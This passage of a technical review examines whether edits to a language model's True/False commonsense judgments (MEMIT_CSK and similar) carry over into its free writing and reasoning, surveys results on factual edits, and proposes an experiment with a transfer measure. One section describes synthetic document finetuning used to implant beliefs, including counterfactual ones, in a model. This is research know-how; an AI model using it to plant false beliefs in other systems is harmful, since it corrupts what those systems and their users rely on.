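For everyday events, the main obstacle is writing the rules. "Dogs are mammals" is easy to state, but a rule that extends a correction about soil and oil to dirt and grease, and not to rocks and fire, must specify what makes a material absorbent. Hase and colleagues identified the same gap in editing generally, which lacks an account of background beliefs. Later systems have the solver choose among a model's most likely answers and can use new information at test time, but they still need a source of judgments about which answers conflict.

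Editors that change a model's knowledge have the same need. Shi, Huang and colleagues propose EchoEdit, an editing framework for the wider consequences of factual updates. They find that existing methods struggle most with questions that take several steps, because old and new information conflict along the way. ConKE handles related cases by having GPT-4o list new instances to edit, which avoids writing rules but relies on GPT-4o to identify where each correction should stop. A memory like BeliefBank's keeps that decision visible, so a person can find and change the rule that led to a rat being classified as a cat.

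## Whether edits carry from classification into open generation

An edited GPT-2 XL may label "Soil absorbs oil" True and still write about an oil spill as if the ground couldn't soak up any of it. Gupta and colleagues didn't test for this, since their edited models only choose between True and False. *Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs* and *ConKE* do test what edited models write, but neither starts from an edited label. These papers therefore don't show whether correcting a model's label also changes what it writes. Indirect evidence comes from how the edits work, from unedited models, and from tests of factual edits.

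### An edit aimed at a label

The doubt about transfer is inferred from how MEMIT works rather than from experimental results. MEMIT_CSK searches for a hidden state at one word that makes the correct label more probable after the model has processed the whole statement. In open generation, the model must predict each word before that word becomes part of its input. For example, when it continues "Soil absorbs", it has to predict the object without having processed one.

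An edit at the object depends on the key at "oil", which isn't in the text yet when the model generates the object. The edit can affect which object the model generates only if the keys at "soil" and "absorbs" happen to overlap with the key at "oil". An edit at the subject or verb does apply, because those words are already in the text. But the search adjusted that edit to favor "True" over "False", not "oil" over "water".

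Suppose a subject edit adds 3 to the model's score for "True" wherever "soil" has appeared, and changes no other score. The model turns scores into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. Before the edit, the score for "True" after the full statement is 1 lower than the score for "False", so "True" gets 27% of the two labels' combined probability. After the edit, its score is 2 higher and it gets 88%. When the text so far is only "Soil absorbs", "True" has a probability of perhaps 0.01% as the next word. The edit multiplies this by about 20, to 0.2%, and lowers the probability of "water" from 70% to 69.9%. The edit therefore corrects the label but barely changes the text the model generates.

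Real edits are probably less clear-cut. A subject edit might change the model's state at "soil" so that it represents soil as more absorbent, which could change both the label and the writing. The PROBE SET results suggest that subject edits spread to other statements about the same subject, including ones that should not change. Such a broad change could affect the model's writing without improving it.

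Two problems complicate any test of whether these edits carry into open generation. First, the edited GPT-2 models had already been fine-tuned as classifiers, which may have damaged their ability to continue an ordinary sentence. Second, the labels mark what is plausible, but a model's choice of next word depends heavily on what is typical. Even a model that judged plausibility perfectly would usually continue "Soil absorbs" with "water", so the absence of "oil" doesn't show that an edit failed. An edit also can't be called successful just because the model never writes about trees kicking balls, since it hardly ever did before. A useful prompt has to bring up the situation being tested, for example with a story in which a tractor leaks oil onto a field.

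### Judging and writing in unedited models

Models' judgments don't reliably match what they write, which makes transfer harder to expect. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) had models produce an answer and then asked the same models whether that answer was correct. A model that answers "15" to 7 + 8 and then denies that 7 + 8 is 15 is inconsistent. GPT-4 was consistent only 76% of the time. Further training on examples where the two answers agreed raised the consistency of Alpaca-30B, a weaker model, from 60% to 93%. Training can therefore narrow the gap, but this training covered both producing and judging answers.

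Models newer than GPT-4 may do better on this test, but *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) still found a large gap using a stricter version. It tested whether a model's scores as a writer and as a judge rank a whole set of possible answers in the same way. This suits commonsense better than checking one answer, because a commonsense question can have many right answers. For example, soil can absorb both water and oil.

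The closest evidence on everyday knowledge comes from *Say What You Mean!* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2023), which studied negative commonsense, or everyday facts about what is not true. Models wrote a sentence from keywords and separately answered a yes/no question about the same knowledge. Given keywords about lions and the ocean, a model might write that lions live in the ocean, even though it correctly answered "no" when asked whether they do. Chen, Shi and colleagues attribute such conflicts partly to negative statements being rare in ordinary text.

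The keyword task exaggerates the problem somewhat, since a model may take a list of words as a request to join them in a positive sentence. Even so, a successful label edit might leave a model that judges a statement correctly but still gets it wrong in writing. A model can also misjudge a statement that it would never get wrong in a story. In that case its writing is already correct, and editing the label could only make the writing worse.

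### Factual edits when the model has to write

Methods that edit facts have an advantage over methods that edit labels, because they optimize the model to produce the words it should write. They still perform much worse in open generation than their usual scores suggest. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested edits on questions that models had answered incorrectly, and let the edited models answer freely. The edits succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in earlier evaluations. Much of the difference arose because the earlier evaluations used teacher forcing.

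Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, scored the same edits in two ways. An edit passes the probability measure if the new answer is more probable than the old one. It passes the generation measure if the model writes the new answer within 50 tokens and never mentions the old one. The table shows results for two methods, MEND and IKE, after 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. MEND was also in the *CaseEdit* comparison. IKE doesn't change the weights, but puts the new fact in the prompt along with examples of how to use such facts.

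| Method and test | Probability measure (%) | Generation measure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MEND, edited fact | 51.5 | 1.8 |
| MEND, paraphrase | 49.3 | 0.7 |
| MEND, facts that should stay the same | 50.1 | 1.3 |
| IKE, edited fact | 68.8 | 0.4 |
| IKE, paraphrase | 72.5 | 0.3 |
| IKE, facts that should stay the same | 80.3 | 37.7 |

All three of MEND's probability scores are close to 50%, which is what a broken model would get by preferring one of two candidates at random. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (He, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model that had solved about half of a set of mathematics problems solved none after just 10 edits with MEND, so MEND may have broken this model too. If so, the gap between 51.5% and 1.8% doesn't mean that the model learned half of the facts but can't write them. It shows only that comparing two probabilities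 can hide a complete collapse, as a True/False score also can.

IKE's 0.4% success rate is even harder to draw conclusions from. He and colleagues also had their models write freely, with another language model grading the answers, and IKE succeeded on 95.85% of questions with Llama 3.1 8B. The two papers used different questions and scoring rules, but IKE simply gives the model the new fact, so the 0.4% rate suggests a problem with that particular set-up.

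Some factual edits made with MEMIT work in generation. After 1,000 edits, Llama 3 8B met the generation standard of Park and colleagues on 90.9% of the edited prompts and 73.2% of paraphrases. The standard is also stricter than it needs to be, because it fails any output that contains the old answer. For example, one edit changed a man's position from bishop to pope. The edited model wrote that he was pope, but its output failed because it also correctly called him the bishop of Rome, a title every pope holds.

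A test that looks for a particular string can also be too lenient. After Llama 3 8B was edited with EMMET, a variant of MEMIT, it produced the new answer in 94.2% of cases, but its score on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, fell from 74.5% to 0.9%. The edited model had lost most of its other abilities, so a test of transfer has to check the quality of the whole text as well as whether it contains the right answer.

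### Text that comes before the answer

People rarely prompt an edited model with the exact wording used in the edit. Park and colleagues put a sentence before that prompt that might make the model more likely to give the old answer. For an edit that made Michael Jordan a soccer player, the sentence might mention basketball or name FIBA, the international basketball federation. MEMIT's success rate on Llama 3 8B fell from 90.9% to 46.4% when the sentence contained the old answer, and to 72.7% when it contained only a related word. Part of the first drop must come from the scoring, since mentioning basketball again can be a reasonable way to continue a text that already mentions it.

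In a separate test that examined only the first 10 tokens of the output, MEMIT succeeded 86.5% of the time after sentences with a related word and 92.4% of the time after random sentences. When the related word came in a user's message in a chat, it succeeded 73.9% of the time. The higher score in the shorter window suggests that many failures in longer outputs occur after the model has already given the new answer.

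The editor CoRE computes each edit with sentences about the old and new answers in front of the prompt, and penalizes differences between the hidden states that these sentences produce. This raised success after a related word from 72.7% to 83.1%. Something similar might help label edits. An editor could search for a state at "soil" that makes "True" more probable after one statement, "yes" more probable after "Can soil absorb oil?", and a sensible continuation more probable in a story about a spill. This would favor edits that change what the tasks have in common. For an object edit, it could work only in texts where "oil" appears before the point to be corrected.

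### Reasoning back to the old answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an edit has to hold through hundreds of words of the model's own text. A study by He and colleagues edited a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, to name Dagobert as the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth. The model first wrote "Dagobert", then "Wait, no", and finally settled on Clovis I, which is neither the new answer nor the correct one. On one dataset, even a single edit with ROME succeeded only 36% of the time. Outputs were limited to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off some answers, but this can't explain most of the failures, because a method that retrieved stored facts and added them to the prompt reached 85% under the same limit.

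*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by asking edited models the same questions with and without reasoning. The edits were either realistic updates, such as a fictional new head of government, or counterfactual ones from an existing dataset, such as Swedish as the official language of Japan. The table gives the percentage of edited facts that the models recalled.

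| Model and type of update | MEMIT, direct answer | MEMIT, after reasoning | AlphaEdit, direct answer | AlphaEdit, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, realistic | 91.2 | 9.6 | 96.5 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3 32B, counterfactual | 93.2 | 28.9 | 97.6 | 35.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, realistic | 89.5 | 36.8 | 98.2 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, counterfactual | 91.8 | 53.8 | 98.0 | 61.0 |

In some of the responses Gao and colleagues examined, a model recalled the new fact, called it "fictional" and returned to what it had originally learned. They attribute this to the implausibility of the updates. But these responses came from models trained with their own method, and the table suggests that implausibility isn't the main problem for MEMIT and AlphaEdit. In both models, these two editors lose more on the realistic updates than on the counterfactual ones. The realistic set has only 38 facts, but the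 differences are large. A simpler explanation is that these editors make the new answer likely right after the question but change little of what the model writes when it approaches the answer another way. The smaller losses in Llama fit this explanation, since Llama wrote much shorter reasoning.

Training on short answers can carry over into reasoning. Gao and colleagues present each update as a background story, such as a news report about the new head of government. The model writes questions that need the new fact as an intermediate step, and a copy that can see the story answers them. A second copy, which usually can't see the story, learns to imitate those answers. In one version, it learns only the final answers. After this training on realistic updates, Qwen3 answered 93.8% of the multi-step test questions correctly when it answered directly and 94.4% when it reasoned first. For counterfactual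 updates, the score fell from 89.0% to 43.6% when it reasoned first, so implausibility probably did matter here. Including the reasoning in the training raised that score to 83.0%.

This is the most encouraging evidence for transfer from a short answer to longer text. But it comes from training small added matrices throughout the network on questions that required the model to use the new fact, and a label edit includes no such training.

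The form of the new information also mattered. When Gao and colleagues replaced the stories with bare statements of the facts and trained on the full reasoning, recall after reasoning fell from 100% to 10.5% for realistic updates and from 97.9% to 2.2% for counterfactual ones. The copy of the model that generated the training answers often wrote that it was using a user-provided fact that conflicted with its existing knowledge, and the copy trained on those answers learned to treat the fact as a temporary instruction.

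Reasoning may be less of an obstacle to commonsense edits than to these factual edits. Most of the factual edits are false, so a model that reasons its way back to the old answer is usually right. A good commonsense correction is true, and reasoning can support it. For example, a model that reasons about soil may recall that it is porous and reach the corrected answer even if the edit has no effect. Reasoning could also undo some doubtful edits, such as the one from 20Q that teaches a model that furnishings don't make noise. Tests become harder to interpret, though, because better writing after an edit might come from reasoning alone, so the unedited model has to reason about the same prompts for comparison.

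### Commonsense edits tested in writing

*Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs* gives its main results for direct generation and doesn't directly compare formats. A caption in the paper describes converting the source data into direct generation, multiple-choice questions and true/false questions, but the examples below it show only prompts and target phrases. The paper gives no separate scores for true/false questions. Those scores would have shown whether an edit that targets a phrase also changes the model's judgment, which is transfer in the opposite direction, from generation to classification.

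In the examples in an appendix to the same paper, a MEMIT edit failed to produce the wanted answer, even when it was repeated five times to make it stronger. The repeated edits made the model write fragments of the target phrase over and over. A measure that rewards similarity to the target might give such text partial credit.

*ConKE* provides some evidence on this opposite direction. Its edits target completions, but its best edited model also improved on multiple-choice questions. Choosing an answer is closer to judging than to writing, so some of the benefit may have carried over from writing to judging. But neither project shows what an edit to a True/False label does.

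Edits may not transfer equally well in both directions. An edit toward "True" only has to influence one word in one format, whereas an edit toward "live happily ever after" has to influence words that are useful in many contexts. A model that finds that phrase likely may also judge it plausible. If transfer works in either direction, it seems more likely to work from generation to classification, but this too is an inference.

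### Training on documents

Instead of editing a label, one can train the model on text that assumes the correct judgment. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied synthetic document finetuning, in which a language model writes many documents consistent with a new fact and the target model trains on them. They tested whether the new belief affected answers several logical steps away, whether it survived challenges and self-scrutiny, and whether the model's internal states represented it like genuine knowledge. Beliefs implanted this way often passed these tests, while prompting and targeted weight edits didn't implant beliefs deeply.

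The method was less reliable for claims that contradict basic knowledge of the world. The beliefs it produced in those cases were brittle and could be distinguished from genuine knowledge in the model's internal states. This limit should matter less for corrections that are true and fit what the model already knows. It would matter for the invented habits in *CaseEdit* and for any mistaken label that an editor tries to teach.

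Someone could correct the judgment about soil by training the model on generated gardening advice, accident reports and stories in which spilled oil soaks into the ground. This would train the model to use the idea in the kind of text it should later write, but it takes far more compute than changing a label. Gao and colleagues' method, which also trains on generated material, took between 0.1 and 0.6 GPU hours per fact with Qwen3 32B. At the lower rate, correcting the 360 errors on PEP3k would take 36 GPU hours.

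Corrections from True to False are harder to put into documents. Ordinary writing seldom mentions that trees don't kick balls, so natural documents would give the model little to learn from. Stating the point explicitly might not help, because Mayne and colleagues found that models trained on claims labeled as fictional can learn them as true. Better documents might describe what trees can do and why moving a ball requires something else, but the cited work doesn't test this for commonsense knowledge.

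### An experiment to measure transfer

A direct test would compare judgment and writing on the same statements in the same model. The model's weights must be editable, and it should be able to judge plausibility without special fine-tuning, so that it still writes normally.

1. Select statements on which nearly all human raters agree and which the model misjudges in several wordings.
2. For each statement, write a prompt that raises the issue without giving the answer. For soil and oil, it could be: "A tractor leaked oil onto a dry field overnight. Describe what the farmer found."
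3. Have the unedited model write ten responses to each prompt. Human raters mark each response as agreeing with the correct judgment, contradicting it or not addressing it.
4. Use the statements that the model gets wrong in both judgment and writing to measure transfer. Use those where only the label is wrong to check whether an edit damages good writing.
5. Change separate copies of the model as shown below, then repeat the label test and the writing test, with and without reasoning. The raters shouldn't know which copy wrote which response.

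| Copy | Change | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Label edits | MEMIT_CSK at the subject, verb or object, in three separate copies | Whether transfer depends on the edited word |
| Phrase edit | The same formula with a correct continuation as the target | What an edit aimed at writing can achieve |
| Documents | Training on text that takes the correct judgment for granted | Whether broader training does better |
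| Prompt only | No change to the weights, with the correct statement in the prompt | How well the model writes when it is told the answer |
| Control edit | The same number of label edits on unrelated statements | How much changes through damage or chance |

The control edit is important because step 4 selects statements on which the model happened to write badly. Some of its later responses will be better by chance, even without a useful edit. A simple measure of transfer corrects for this:

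T = (W_edit − W_control) / (L_edit − L_control)

Here W is the percentage of responses that agree with the correct judgment, and L is the percentage of correct labels. Suppose the label edit raises L to 90% and W to 35%, while in the control copy L is 10% and W is 27%. Then T is 8/80, or 0.1, so the writing improved a tenth as much as the labels did. With 200 statements, the 8-point difference in W could be due to chance, since its standard error is about 4.6 points if each statement counts as one independent observation and W is near 30%. Confirming an effect this small would take several times as many statements.

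A smaller test would need no raters and could use the existing GPT-2 models, if they can still continue a sentence. It would compare the probability of "oil" after "Soil absorbs" before and after each kind of edit. An object edit should hardly change this probability. A subject or verb edit could, and it should change the probability of "oil" more than that of objects soil can't absorb, such as "fire". If both probabilities rise together, the edit has made the model less selective about soil in general. If neither changes but the label does, the edit has probably changed only how the model answers the True/False question.
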